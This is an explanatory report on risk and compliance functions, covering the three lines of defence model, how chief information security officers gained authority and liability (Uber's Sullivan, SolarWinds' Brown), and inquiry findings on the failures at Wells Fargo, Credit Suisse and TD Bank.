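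The UK has kept its Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) while simplifying it. The government and regulators want to halve its burden while keeping individual accountability, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, lists the first changes in its *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026). They cover matters such as criminal record checks, references and statements of responsibilities, and most took effect on April 24, 2026. Larger cuts need an act of Parliament.

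### One loan through the three lines

*Who's on first, what's on second, who's covering third?* (2019), an article by the Australian consulting firm Rhizome, quotes the Basel Committee's 2015 description of the three lines. The business unit is the first line and owns the risk it takes on. The second line includes compliance and the risk department, which identifies, measures and monitors risk across the bank, independently of the business. Internal audit is the third line, and its job is to assure the board that the arrangement works.

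Suppose a property developer asks a bank for $40 million to build warehouses. A loan officer in the business lending unit collects the developer's accounts, orders a valuation of the site and estimates the rents. She gives the loan a risk rating and proposes an interest rate. Her unit earns the income from the loan and takes the loss if the developer stops paying, which is what it means to own the risk.

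The file then goes to a credit officer in the risk department. He recalculates the developer's ability to pay with rents 20 percent lower and finds it uncomfortably tight. Unlike the loan officer, he can also see other units' loans to warehouse developers. The bank already has $980 million in such loans and a limit of $1 billion. Meanwhile a compliance officer finds out who owns the developer's company, checks the names against sanctions lists and asks where the owners' own money came from.

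The model does not settle whether the second line can stop the loan, so what happens next depends on the bank. According to Rhizome, at most Australian deposit-taking banks the credit risk department and the business must jointly approve larger business loans or exceptions to policy. In such a bank, the credit officer could agree on condition that the developer puts in more money and the bank sells $20 million of the loan to another lender to stay within the limit. In a bank where risk staff may only "challenge" or "oversee", the loan officer could record the credit officer's concerns and still lend the full amount. Rhizome describes cases where this role has turned into that of a devil's advocate whose advice the business plays down.

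A year later an internal auditor picks fifty loans to review, including this one. She checks whether an approved valuer assessed the site and whether both officers signed before the money went out. She finds that the credit officer signed four days after the payment. Her report goes to the board's audit committee, which can demand that the unit change how it works, but the developer already has the money.

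Trades happen too quickly for this sequence. A trader can buy $40 million of bonds in seconds, so the risk department has to set limits beforehand and check them against a report at the end of the day. Its authority then depends on who can raise a limit and whether the report shows the positions that matter. A limit does little to restrain a desk that can get it raised by telephone on the afternoon it needs more.

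### Where the model came from

Nobody has established who invented the model. Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018), in *Three Lines of Defence*, call its origins "opaque" and its effectiveness "untested", although financial firms in many countries use it. Howard Davies used to chair the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator. According to Turner, the FSA first referred to the model in a 2003 policy statement, where it observed that a number of firms had already adopted it. She rejects the view, held by some people, that the model came from military strategy or sport.

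Banks were therefore using the model before regulators recommended it. The FSA's observation doesn't show why. Banks may have found that the model worked, or they may have liked a structure that was easy to diagram for regulators and left most decisions with the business units.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, gave the model its standard form in a 2013 position paper. The IIA wanted every firm, whatever its size, to have all three lines and to combine them only in exceptional circumstances. It had some self-interest, since the model gives internal auditors a permanent place in every firm. But it also recognized the real problem that specialists in several departments may duplicate each other's work or each assume that someone else is handling a risk.

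The IIA began reviewing the model in 2019 and published a new version in July 2020. *Three Lines of Defense* (Hoefer, Cooke and Curry, 2020) says the IIA dropped the word "defense" to signal that managing risk should help a firm reach its goals as well as protect it. The new version allows a firm to blend the first and second lines, while internal audit stays independent of management. This suits a small firm that cannot afford separate departments. It is less welcome to a risk officer at a large bank, because a business head who wants control of the risk officer's team can now cite the IIA's model.

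### The case against the model

The most damaging criticism came from the UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which examined the culture of British banks. In its 2013 report, as quoted by Rhizome, the commission found that the three lines model appeared to have promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that responsibilities had become blurred, risk and compliance staff lacked the status to challenge the front line, and much of the system had turned into box-ticking.

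Three lines of defense can look safer than they are if they rely on the same information. Suppose each line misses one bad loan in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss the same bad loan less than 1 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). Now suppose half of each line's misses come from a false valuation in the file, which all three rely on and none can detect. At least 10 percent of bad loans then get through. A board that assumed the lines were independent would underestimate that share by a factor of more than ten.

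The second line lacks status partly because business units often pay better and attract more experienced people, and because it may lack the skills to question what they do. Turner reports that the Financial Stability Institute, which supports bank supervisors around the world, found both weaknesses when it analyzed major banking scandals. She adds that human resources is usually responsible for pay policy, which strongly influences how much risk people take, but firms rarely treat human resources as part of the model.

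Boundaries between the lines are also hard to draw. In 2014 the Basel Committee found that banks had put some responsibilities in the wrong line. Turner cites a poll of 113 compliance, risk and audit executives in which 61 percent were only "somewhat confident" that their organization could match each risk and control to a responsible person, and 15 percent were not confident at all. The poll is small, and one of its sponsors, Riskonnect, sells risk management software. But the model's basic purpose is to make clear who is responsible for what, so even this rough result counts against it.

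The remaining criticism, like the consultants' complaint about drug quality units, is that business units stop taking responsibility for their risks once others check them. This is also the main argument for leaving risk with the units altogether. The loan officer may know that the developer's main tenant is thinking of leaving. If she alone decides on the loan, and loses money if it fails, she has good reason to act on what she knows. If a credit officer decides, her task becomes getting his approval, and she may leave the tenant's plans out of the file. If the loan then fails, she can say that he approved it, and he can say that he relied on her file. A senior FCA official made a milder version of this argument in 2014. He supported the three lines but thought the fair treatment of customers belonged firmly in the first.

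The argument is strong where a unit can see a risk and will pay for it, but many of a bank's risks don't meet those conditions. The loan officer collects her bonus this year, while the developer may default in four years, when the officer works somewhere else. Neither she nor her unit can see how much the rest of the bank has lent on warehouses. If the bank fails, depositors or the government may bear part of the loss. Strong units can also cause harm, as at Wells Fargo, where employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without customers' consent. The investigation its board commissioned partly blamed a structure that gave division heads too much autonomy. A bank can reduce these problems by delaying bonuses and taking them back after losses, but someone outside the unit still has to add up the warehouse loans across the bank.

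### The defenders' reply and the attempts at repair

Defenders of the model blame poor implementation. When the OCC fined Citigroup $400 million in 2020, it found that the bank had not clearly defined roles and responsibilities for risk, and Turner asks how the model could have functioned there. She also cites a defense by the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, which says an effective version needs regular testing, updates as the business changes, and evidence that people debate and challenge decisions.

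This reply is reasonable in any single case, but it becomes less convincing with each failure. If every success counts for the model and every failure shows that a bank applied it badly, no evidence could count against it. A model that large, well-funded banks keep applying badly may also be too difficult to apply. Comparing similar banks with and without the three lines would give better evidence, but few banks are without them.

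Some banks have responded by giving the second line more power to decide. Commonwealth Bank of Australia added the "approval or acceptance of risk" to its risk teams' duties after a regulator's inquiry found that their influence had become too weak. Rhizome argues that a business can still own its risks when the second line has such powers, because the business still gains or loses from each deal. Other institutions let the CRO take a disagreement to the board's risk committee. Rhizome considers this a drastic step, and a CRO who has to keep working with the same executives may save it for rare cases. Joint approval is easier to use because the business has to ask for it every time.

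Directors can also gauge the second line's influence. The Dutch central bank suggests that they ask how much of the second line's advice the business adopts, and that they support a department that the others ignore. A high adoption rate can mislead, since risk staff could raise it by recommending only what the business already wants.

Another common fix, which people in the industry call "line 1.5", moves control staff into the business units to help design and test controls. These staff hear about new products early, and the unit's managers may take advice more readily from someone who understands their work. But the staff may become too friendly with colleagues to report a problem, as Turner warns, and managers may leave risk entirely to them. If the unit's head also sets their bonuses, the control staff lose much of the protection that the Basel Committee wanted for compliance in 2005.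 Other banks instead split the second line into one part that writes policy and another that tests whether controls work.

Hoefer and colleagues doubt that redrawing the lines will help much. They think the outcome depends more on trust between business and risk staff, and on whether employees feel able to object when they first see something risky. One of them, Thomas Curry, was Comptroller of the Currency when the OCC adopted its heightened standards, so his doubts about structure deserve some weight. But he also advises Starling, which sells software for predicting employees' behavior, and the article recommends such tools.

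The Financial Stability Institute proposed adding bank supervisors and external auditors as a fourth line. An examiner does not depend on the bank for her bonus, and she can help a risk officer whose own executives ignore him. Opponents reply that a bank should be able to stay within its own limits without relying on regulators, and that the bank cannot control people outside the firm. The strength of a fourth line also depends on the powers that governments give it, and US examiners lost some of theirs in November 2026.

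## Information security: from technical staff to accountable executives

In 1987, US regulators required banks to name a compliance officer. A bank created the first chief information security officer (CISO) post in 1995 after a break-in, although no rule required it. Later CISOs gained legal backing slowly, mostly from rules on what companies must disclose. Two security chiefs have been defendants in federal court.

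### A break-in at Citicorp

In June 1994, Citicorp, Citibank's parent company, discovered that hackers had broken into the system its corporate customers used to transfer money. The hackers had moved about $11 million, though the bank lost only $400,000 in the end. Citicorp did not announce the theft, which became public when the FBI sought to extradite the main suspect, Vladimir Levin, from Britain. The board feared for the bank's reputation and told the chief executive to hire someone to prevent another break-in, according to SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*, a 2021 interview with Steve Katz, who got the job.

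Katz recalled, in an interview quoted by ISC2, a professional body for security specialists, that a recruiter called him about a job with a title nobody had used before. He was running security at Morgan Guaranty, a competitor of Citicorp, and went to the first talks mainly to find out what had happened to Citicorp so he could prevent it at Morgan.

Katz's first task was to keep the bank's customers. He visited the 20 largest, explained what had gone wrong and what he was changing, and suggested that they ask their other banks about security too. Several called back to say that those banks refused to discuss it. Citicorp lost no customers. Katz built a team of about 600 full-time and part-time staff, which the risk of losing large corporate clients could justify far more easily than a $400,000 loss could.

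Katz had already learned to explain security in terms of the business. At Morgan, after a demonstration found viruses on the bank's computers, he asked the directors to imagine a trader watching the sixes and sevens on his screen turn into nines. They asked how much a fix would cost. He said $400,000, and they told him to buy it. Katz recalled this decades later, after a successful career, and he mentions no occasion when the approach failed.

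Katz (1997) described a similar virus to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. A banking regulator already held boards responsible for disaster recovery plans, and Katz wanted boards to oversee information security in the same way. He also recommended that contracts with hardware and software suppliers define security requirements. New York's financial regulator adopted versions of both ideas twenty years later.

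### Reporting to the chief information officer

Katz owed his job to the board, but most other security heads worked for the chief information officer (CIO), the executive who runs a company's computer systems. According to *From Humble Beginnings* (Vasquez, 2024), a history of the role, before 2000 they were usually managers, directors or system administrators in the computing department. NASCIO (2006), the association of US state CIOs, cites a study of fourteen universities in which the vast majority of CISOs reported to a senior computing executive. SecurityWeek wrote in 2021 that this was still the most common arrangement.

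Katz thought the role had gone wrong because of this reporting line. A CIO's job is to introduce new systems that help the business work better, often at the expense of security. The CISO is most likely to ask for a delay, and the CIO can fire her or make her job very difficult. The CIO brings in no revenue directly, but on launch day his interests are much the same as a revenue unit's. If the directors hear about security only through him, they depend on him to report weaknesses in systems he built.

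Katz told a story about a CIO he reported to, who insisted on installing a system that Katz considered too risky. The CIO threatened to fire him. Katz replied that he would speak to the board first, and that the CIO would have to explain to the directors why he had refused his security chief's advice. SecurityWeek warns that the story may be apocryphal. Such a reply works only for a security chief who can get a meeting with the board and is prepared to lose the job.

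The usual arrangement, in which the CISO reports to the CIO, has advantages. The CIO's staff carry out most security fixes, and a CISO in the same department hears about new systems early and can ask a colleague to install a patch. The CIO cannot fire a CISO who works elsewhere, but she still needs his engineers and may not find out about a system until it is ready to launch. Katz would still have preferred to report to the chief executive or, failing that, the chief risk officer.

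### Breach laws, customers and insurers

From July 2003, a California law required companies to tell people when a security breach had exposed their personal information. A well-publicized breach at the data broker ChoicePoint in February 2005 prompted other states to act, and by early 2007 more than two-thirds had similar laws, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Disclosing Information Security Breaches Under Privacy and Securities Laws* (2007). Before these laws, a company could often stay silent about a breach, leaving the people affected to bear the harm without knowing its source. Afterwards, a security chief who wanted to encrypt two million customers' records could point out that the company would have to write to all of them if the records leaked.

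For a 2007 study, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, asked security chiefs what had changed under breach notification laws. The study combined a literature review with in-depth interviews with "several" CISOs or their equivalents, according to *CSO Perspective on Security Breach Notification Laws* (2007), an announcement from TRUST, one of the study's funders. The security chiefs reported that the duty to notify "empowered them to implement new access controls, auditing measures, and encryption", according to a passage reproduced in *Security-Breach Notification Laws* (2007) by the security writer Bruce Schneier. Departments also began to cooperate because they had to monitor who was using the data, and news of breaches at other companies kept attention on the problem.

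This is direct testimony that a law strengthened the people inside companies who wanted more security. But the sample was small, and the study did not compare these companies with others that had no duty to notify. The law's pressure also depends on how customers react. CIO Insight's *California Data Breach Law Defines Disclosure Requirements* mentions a Berkeley survey in which about 28 percent of people who received a notification letter did not understand the possible consequences of the breach. The original law did not specify what the letters must contain, and California later added requirements.

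Business customers can apply pressure before anything leaks. When a bank refuses to buy software from a supplier that lacks certain protections, the supplier's CISO can ask for those protections as a condition of the sale, and the head of sales becomes her ally. Cyber insurers can apply similar pressure by charging more, or refusing coverage, when an applicant gives poor answers about its protections. In both cases outsiders set the priorities, so a CISO may quickly get money for a control that appears on every customer's questionnaire but struggle to fund a more urgent repair that no customer has asked about.

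### New York's annual filing and the SEC's four days

The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) regulates banks, insurers and other financial companies licensed in the state. Its cybersecurity rule took effect in March 2017 and has required companies to certify their compliance every year since February 2018, according to NYDFS's *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 23 § 500.21* (2017).

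The department strengthened the rule in November 2023. Under NYDFS's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023), each company must have a CISO who reports in writing to the board or an equivalent body at least once a year on the main risks, how well the security program works, and plans for fixing serious weaknesses. The CISO must also promptly tell the board or senior officers about important events between reports. Directors must understand security well enough to oversee it, with help from advisers if necessary, and confirm that managers have given it enough resources. The rule also requires companies to have written policies on the minimum security practices they demand from suppliers, which gives a New York bank's security staff a legal reason to insist on those practices.

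The department considered giving the CISO more power. A revised draft defined the CISO as someone with "adequate authority" to manage security risks, including the ability to direct sufficient resources to the program, according to the law firm BakerHostetler's summary, *NYDFS Issues Revised Proposed Second Amendment to Its Cybersecurity Regulation*. The department dropped those words from the final definition. The CISO oversees and carries out the program and enforces the company's policy, but managers and directors make the decisions about money. The section on the CISO does not specify a superior, so she can still report to the CIO.

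The CISO's most useful power may come from an annual filing requirement. Each year, she and the company's highest-ranking executive must file a notice of compliance, according to Data Protection Report's *NYDFS releases major update to Part 500 cybersecurity requirements* (2023). They must either certify that the company materially complied with the whole rule or acknowledge that it did not. If it did not, they must identify the gaps and either give a timetable for closing them or confirm that they are already closed.

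Suppose the CISO of an insurance company knows that a claims system lacks protections the rule requires, and the CIO has postponed the work twice. In January the CISO tells the chief executive that she cannot certify compliance. He can pay for the work, or admit the gap to the regulator with a date for closing it. Because the word "materially" is open to argument, he can also press her to call the gap immaterial, as managers at the drug maker Wittman did when they downgraded a deviation to "minor".

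The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what US public companies tell investors, adopted its own cybersecurity disclosure rules in 2023. As Vasquez explains, a company must disclose an incident within four business days of determining that it is material. A CISO now has a part in that decision, which lawyers and finance executives would otherwise make among themselves, because they need her to tell them what the intruders took. But anyone who would rather not disclose has a reason to argue that the incident is minor, and she may be the only person involved who can show otherwise.

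### Accepting a risk in writing

Security staff usually find more flaws than a company can fix at once, so someone has to decide which can wait. Many companies use written risk acceptance, in which a named business owner signs to accept the risk of leaving a flaw unfixed. Procedures differ, but a hypothetical retailer can illustrate the steps.

In early November, a software maker announces a serious flaw in the system that sends the retailer's orders to its warehouses, and releases a patch. Company policy allows 30 days to install it. Installing the patch would shut the system down for two days, costing $400,000 in lost sales in November but only $50,000 in February. The head of warehouses asks to wait.

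A security analyst first writes down what an intruder could do with the flaw and estimates that a break-in would cost $8 million. She puts the chance of one in the next 90 days at roughly 6 percent, or 3 percent if the company cuts the system off from the internet and watches every login. Both the loss and the chances are rough guesses. With the precautions, waiting to patch adds an expected loss of $240,000 and saves $350,000, so it makes sense. Without them, the expected loss would be $480,000, and the company should install the patch at once.

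The retailer lets department heads accept risks of up to $1 million, so the chief operating officer, who is responsible for the warehouses and can pay for the repair, signs the acceptance for this one. The CISO signs only to confirm that the description is accurate and the precautions are in place. The acceptance lasts 90 days, and the company enters it in a register that its auditors can read.

When the term ends in February, the company should install the patch and close the record, but the head of warehouses asks for another 90 days because his staff are busy. Waiting now saves almost nothing and adds another $240,000 of expected loss, so the CISO advises against the extension in writing. The chief operating officer can still renew, but he has to sign a new assessment with her objection attached. The policy also needs to specify what happens if nobody signs, for example that the CISO disconnects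 the system or takes the matter to the chief executive. Otherwise the system stays unpatched and the 90-day limit has no effect.

The procedure changes who has to answer for a break-in. Without it, the chief operating officer could have phoned the CISO and told her to leave the system alone, and she would probably have taken the blame later. The procedure also helps her with colleagues. Vasquez describes employees who avoided the security team because "they always say no". With risk acceptance, the CISO can let a project go ahead on conditions while someone else takes responsibility for the remaining risk.

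Sign-off can easily become a formality. If the retailer keeps renewing and the chance of a break-in stays at 3 percent a quarter, the chance over two years is about 22 percent (1 − 0.97^8), even though each renewal looked like a small risk. A busy executive may sign the forms unread, and some signatories will have left by the time anything goes wrong. A CISO may also begin to collect signatures to protect herself instead of arguing for repairs. The customers whose data the intruders take never agreed to the risk, and an unpatched flaw can affect a great many of them, as it did at the credit bureau Equifax in 2017.

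New York's rule contains a narrow version of the same idea. Large companies must automatically block commonly used passwords on their own systems. If that isn't feasible, the CISO may approve an alternative that is about as secure or better. The approval must be in writing and renewed at least once a year, which prevents a permanent exception. But because the CISO signs it, the responsibility stays with her instead of moving to the business.

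### Joseph Sullivan and the Uber breach

Joseph Sullivan was the first corporate official to face criminal charges in the United States over his handling of a hack, according to Daily Journal's *9th Circuit panel skeptical of appeal by ex-Uber security chief and attorney* (2024). He was a former federal prosecutor who became chief security officer of the ride-hailing company Uber in 2015. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, was already investigating Uber over a 2014 breach. Sullivan gave FTC staff a presentation on the company's security and testified about its use of encryption. In August 2016 he also became deputy general counsel.

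That October, hackers found access keys in Uber's private code and used them to copy unencrypted data, including the names and license numbers of about 600,000 drivers. The Ninth Circuit appeals court's opinion, *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), describes what followed. Uber's "bug bounty" program paid outside researchers for reporting flaws. Sullivan and a group of colleagues tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign an agreement that presented the theft as research under this program. He helped draft the agreement, which did not mention that the hackers had downloaded data. He told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed. He did not tell the general counsel, though he told other employees that he had.

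Nobody at Uber informed the FTC, and Sullivan approved new statements to the agency that the company's stored data was encrypted. In 2017 he told Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, about the incident, but falsely claimed that the hackers had downloaded nothing. When Khosrowshahi learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceedings and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a serious crime and concealing it. The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* reports that he was sentenced to three years' probation in 2023 and that the hackers had also taken the personal details of 57 million customers.

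On appeal, Sullivan argued that the agreement had authorized the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The Ninth Circuit replied that access is either authorized or not at the moment it happens. Sullivan also argued that he had no personal duty to disclose anything to the FTC. But Uber had that duty, and the court was sure that the jury had convicted him of causing the company to break it. The court also found no legal support for his defense that he had told Kalanick about the breach. It upheld both convictions in March 2025 and refused to rehear the case that November. The case ended on June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court declined to take it (U.S. Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026).

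### The SEC against SolarWinds and Timothy Brown

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. In December 2020 it disclosed an attack, later known as SUNBURST, which it attributes to Russia. The SEC sued the company and its CISO, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. The SEC's announcement, *SolarWinds Corporation and Timothy G. Brown*, alleged that Brown knew about the company's weaknesses but failed to resolve them or, at times, to raise them sufficiently within the company. The SEC's evidence included an internal document from September 2020, which Brown had received, warning that security problems were appearing faster than the engineering teams could fix them.

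The accusation that lasted longest concerned a public "Security Statement" in which SolarWinds claimed, among other things, to have adequate password rules and access controls. The SEC alleged that the company and Brown knew of widespread and persistent failures in these areas, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024).

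In July 2024 a federal judge threw out most of the suit, including the SEC's theory that the law on internal accounting controls also covers cybersecurity, but let the claims about the Security Statement continue. Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO* reports that the judge found the SEC had alleged enough to suggest that Brown had the state of mind fraud requires, and that he had made misstatements in the Security Statement and had spread and promoted it. The SEC had not yet proved anything, because at this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would break the law if they were true.

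The case never went to trial, and no court decided whether the statement was false. The two sides told the court in July 2025 that they had a settlement in principle, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025). Instead, the SEC dropped the suit on November 20, 2025, after Brown had been a defendant for just over two years. The SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) bars the agency from suing again over the same conduct and leaves each side to pay its own costs. The agency cited the judge's ruling and its own discretion but added that its decision does not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

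### Grounds to refuse, or a scapegoat

A CISO can use these cases as leverage. If a chief executive asks her to keep a breach from a regulator, she can answer that Sullivan was criminally convicted for doing that, even though he had told his own chief executive. If the sales department wants to advertise protections that the company lacks, she can point out that Brown spent two years as a defendant. In both situations she is refusing to deceive someone outside the company. The cases help her much less when she wants the CIO to delay a launch or install a patch.

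Many security chiefs see personal liability as a way to blame someone who never had the power to fix the problem. InformationWeek's *SolarWinds, CISO Targeted in SEC Lawsuit* quotes SolarWinds as saying that the suit "should alarm" security professionals across the country, although the company, as a defendant, had its own reasons to think so. The SEC did partly blame Brown for problems that only the engineering teams could fix, and its evidence showed that those teams could not keep up. In Sullivan's case, prosecutors did not charge Kalanick, who also knew about the breach.

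The scapegoat argument fits the SolarWinds suit better than the Uber case. Sullivan was a senior executive and a lawyer who helped write a misleading agreement, and the jury convicted him of concealing a breach, which an honest CISO would not have done, even one without power. The SolarWinds complaint accused Brown of deception and also criticized how he did his job. The judge let only the deception claim proceed, and it was never tested at trial. Drug executives have a clearer rule in *Park*, which lets them argue in their defense that they were powerless to prevent the violation.

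Liability may also change what CISOs write down. The SEC built part of its case on internal warnings, so a nervous CISO might prefer to raise problems by phone. That would weaken risk acceptance, which depends on a written record. But the SEC also accused Brown of not raising problems enough, so a CISO with no record of her warnings may find it harder to defend herself.

New York's annual filing avoids some of these difficulties. It is due even if there has been no breach, the chief executive must also sign it, and a CISO who lacks the money to comply can lawfully report the gap. She can therefore use her signature to get a repair done, while neither court case would help her do that. But the company can still replace her before the filing is due, and the rule's section on the CISO doesn't protect her from dismissal.

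## What official inquiries found when risk functions failed

When a risk function fails badly enough, boards hire law firms, prosecutors collect emails and legislators hold hearings. Their findings contain details that companies normally keep private, such as who gave a warning and what reply they got. In most of the eight failures below, at banks, drug makers and technology companies, someone inside saw the problem early but could not get others to act.

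### Wells Fargo: risk staff who worked for the unit they checked

From at least 2002, some branch employees at Wells Fargo met their sales targets by giving customers accounts or cards they had not asked for. The bank's independent directors later hired the law firm Shearman & Sterling to find out why this had continued, and the results appear in Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017).

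Carrie Tolstedt ran the Community Bank, the division that included the branches. Its group risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, reported to Tolstedt and had only a secondary reporting line to the risk department at headquarters. Michael Loughlin, the bank's chief risk officer, could not order a business unit to change anything. He could try to persuade its managers or take a problem to the chief executive and the board.

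By 2012 Loughlin was worried that sales pressure was leading staff to sell customers products they did not need. He asked the Community Bank to explain its sales goals to a committee of senior executives, and its representatives gave a presentation with a lot of jargon and few figures. Eight days later he spoke at a meeting of West Coast managers organized by Lisa Stevens, a regional leader who had told him the goals were unrealistic. Tolstedt then called Stevens and told her to stop talking to Loughlin and to "toe the line".

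That October the Community Bank's head of planning and finance, quoting the investor Charlie Munger, wrote to Loughlin that high goals "increase the percentage of cheating". Loughlin replied that revenue targets might work better than counting products sold, and added, "Just thinking out loud." He asked for a presentation on staff turnover but postponed it when Tolstedt objected. The committee heard it in June 2013 and learned that 42 percent of branch and call-center staff had left in the previous year.

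The bank had other evidence. The share of new accounts into which customers put more than a token sum fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent by 2012. The Community Bank was losing about 1,000 employees a year over sales violations. The executive in charge of operational risk knew this number and thought it low for such a large division. Loughlin did not hear it until April 2014, and it surprised him.

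Loughlin did not use some of the influence he had. He had put sales practices on the board's list of significant risks in early 2014, but over that year he came to think the Community Bank was improving. In February 2015 the risk report to the board lowered its rating of the danger from "high" to "medium". That month he advised directors against cutting the pay of the division's leaders, though he considered it a "close call". Less than three months later, the Los Angeles city attorney sued the bank.

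The directors had incomplete information too. In May 2015 their risk committee asked how many people the whole Community Bank had fired for sales violations. The presentation mentioned 230 people but not the total. The board learned from legal settlements in September 2016 that the bank had fired about 5,300 people in just over five years.

In the fall of 2013, the bank moved Russ Anderson's secondary reporting line from the operational risk executive to Loughlin. Loughlin thought she became more open afterward, but never open enough. This is a rare chance to compare a risk officer's behavior before and after a change in reporting line, although the *Los Angeles Times* began publishing articles about the bank's sales practices that same fall, which may also have made her more forthcoming.

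After the scandal, Wells Fargo abolished product sales goals in its branches and took back or withheld more than $180 million in senior leaders' pay. In 2016 it moved 4,100 risk employees from the business units to the central department, so group risk officers now report to the CRO. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee concluded that the managers and directors in charge after 2016 failed to fix the damage. In 2018 the Federal Reserve limited the bank's total assets until it improved its risk management. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted that limit seven years later, and the Federal Reserve (2026) ended the whole enforcement action after two outside reviews. A limit on growth gives the heads of revenue units a reason to want better risk management, but the bank changed so much in those years that nobody can say how much the limit contributed.

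Regulators also pursued the people whose job had been to object. The OCC (2025) found that Russ Anderson had failed to credibly challenge Wells Fargo's incentive pay program and imposed a $10 million penalty. She appealed, and the agency then settled without a payment, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*. Loughlin had earlier agreed to pay $1.25 million. The OCC (2025) announced that two former audit executives, whom it had ordered to pay $8.5 million in total, had settled for $100,000 and $50,000. A risk officer could learn from these cases that staying quiet can lead to years of litigation, but could not predict the penalty from them.

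### Credit Suisse: limits that nobody enforced

Credit Suisse's risk department did not report to the business it checked. It limited how much the bank could lose on each client, and it knew that one client, Archegos Capital Management, exceeded its limits for most of a year. Archegos invested the personal fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. In March 2021 Archegos could not pay, and the bank lost about $5.5 billion. The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for the board, and its findings appear in Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021).

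Archegos bet on share prices through swaps, contracts in which Credit Suisse paid it any gains on a set of shares and collected any losses. The bank held collateral, called margin, in case Archegos could not pay. In 2019 Archegos pointed out that a rival bank required less margin, and Credit Suisse cut the standard margin on Archegos's swaps from an average of 20 percent to 7.5 percent. The margin was also fixed in dollars, so it covered a smaller percentage of the position as prices rose. For example, $7.5 million of margin covers 7.5 percent of a $100 million position, but only 5 percent once the shares are worth $150 million.

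The risk department used two limits. One set a $20 million cap on the likely maximum loss if Archegos defaulted, excluding the most extreme cases. By August 2020 the estimate was almost $530 million. The other set a $250 million cap on the loss in a simulated market crash, and in July 2020 the simulated loss reached $828 million.

The business disputed how the bank measured the risk, arguing that a milder simulation called "Bad Week" suited Archegos better than "Severe Equity Crash". The risk department agreed, but Archegos still exceeded the limit by nearly two times. Risk staff had meanwhile stopped trusting the measure with the $20 million limit because the bank had changed the calculation. In early 2021 they lowered Archegos's credit rating but raised that limit to $50 million, although the bank's guidance allowed only $10 million for a client with that rating. They also doubled the crash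 limit.

The business that handled Archegos had its own risk team. When the team's head died in 2020, the job went to a sales manager who had dealt with Archegos for years. The credit analyst who covered Archegos complained to his supervisor that the team was short of reliable staff and that "a salesperson learning the role" was running it. The supervisor agreed, but when the two of them raised Archegos with the team, the team said it was making progress. A committee of senior executives discussed Archegos in September 2020, set no deadline, and did not return to it for almost six months.

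In February 2021, Credit Suisse's risk department suggested asking Archegos for another $1 billion in collateral. The business refused, saying this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". It asked for $750 million instead and got $500 million, most of which Archegos already had on deposit at the bank. That month, engineers calculated that the rules covering Archegos's other trades would require $3 billion more for its swaps. Paul, Weiss, the law firm that investigated for the bank, found no evidence that the head of the business's risk team passed this number to the risk department.

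The strongest evidence of unused authority comes from the last two weeks. By then, staff had told the payments group to send Archegos nothing without approval from both the business and the risk department. Between March 11 and 19, Archegos took back $2.4 billion of excess collateral while ignoring the bank's requests for new margin terms. Both departments approved every payment. Archegos may have been entitled to the money under the existing terms, but the bank's contract let it change those terms and demand more margin on three days' notice.

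In 2020, Credit Suisse combined its top risk and compliance jobs under one executive, Lara Warner. She recalled first hearing about Archegos on March 24, 2021, two days before the default. The merged job may have given her too much to follow, but the information had stopped at a committee below her, so a chief risk officer with no other duties might not have heard either. She left in April, and the bank split the job again.

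The bank had recently had a similar but smaller failure. In March 2020 the hedge fund Malachite defaulted and cost it $214 million, after bringing in only $6.9 million of revenue over the whole relationship. The board demanded an investigation, which led to the creation of the committee that later discussed Archegos. The committee put little pressure on anyone to act, since it didn't set a deadline.

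After Archegos, Credit Suisse set strict time limits for correcting breaches. It ousted nine executives, punished 23 people in total and recovered about $70 million in pay, according to Bloomberg. In March 2023, after further losses of confidence, the bank came close to insolvency and UBS agreed to take it over. *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), by the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, reports 108 on-site reviews of the bank between 2018 and 2022, which produced 382 demands for action, 113 of them high-risk or critical. FINMA concludes that even intensive supervision has limits, and asks for new powers such as the right to impose fines. FINMA has an interest in that conclusion, but judging by these numbers, outside pressure seems to achieve little if managers can treat each demand as a separate task.

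### TD Bank: a compliance budget that could not grow

TD Bank's American business had a qualified compliance officer, written policies and staff who understood the gaps in its defenses against money laundering, but not enough money to close them. The bank accepted the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts* as true when it pleaded guilty in 2024, so these findings are better established than an accusation would be.

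Between 2014 and 2023, senior executives at TD expected every department to keep its budget flat from year to year, a policy they called the "flat cost paradigm". The US compliance officer could not set her own budget or hire anyone without approval from the group's chief anti-money-laundering officer. The anti-money-laundering department spent less on the US program in fiscal 2021 than in 2018, while the US bank's profits rose about 26 percent. In 2019 the group's chief anti-money-laundering officer wrote to a senior executive about the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance, but the US budget barely changed.

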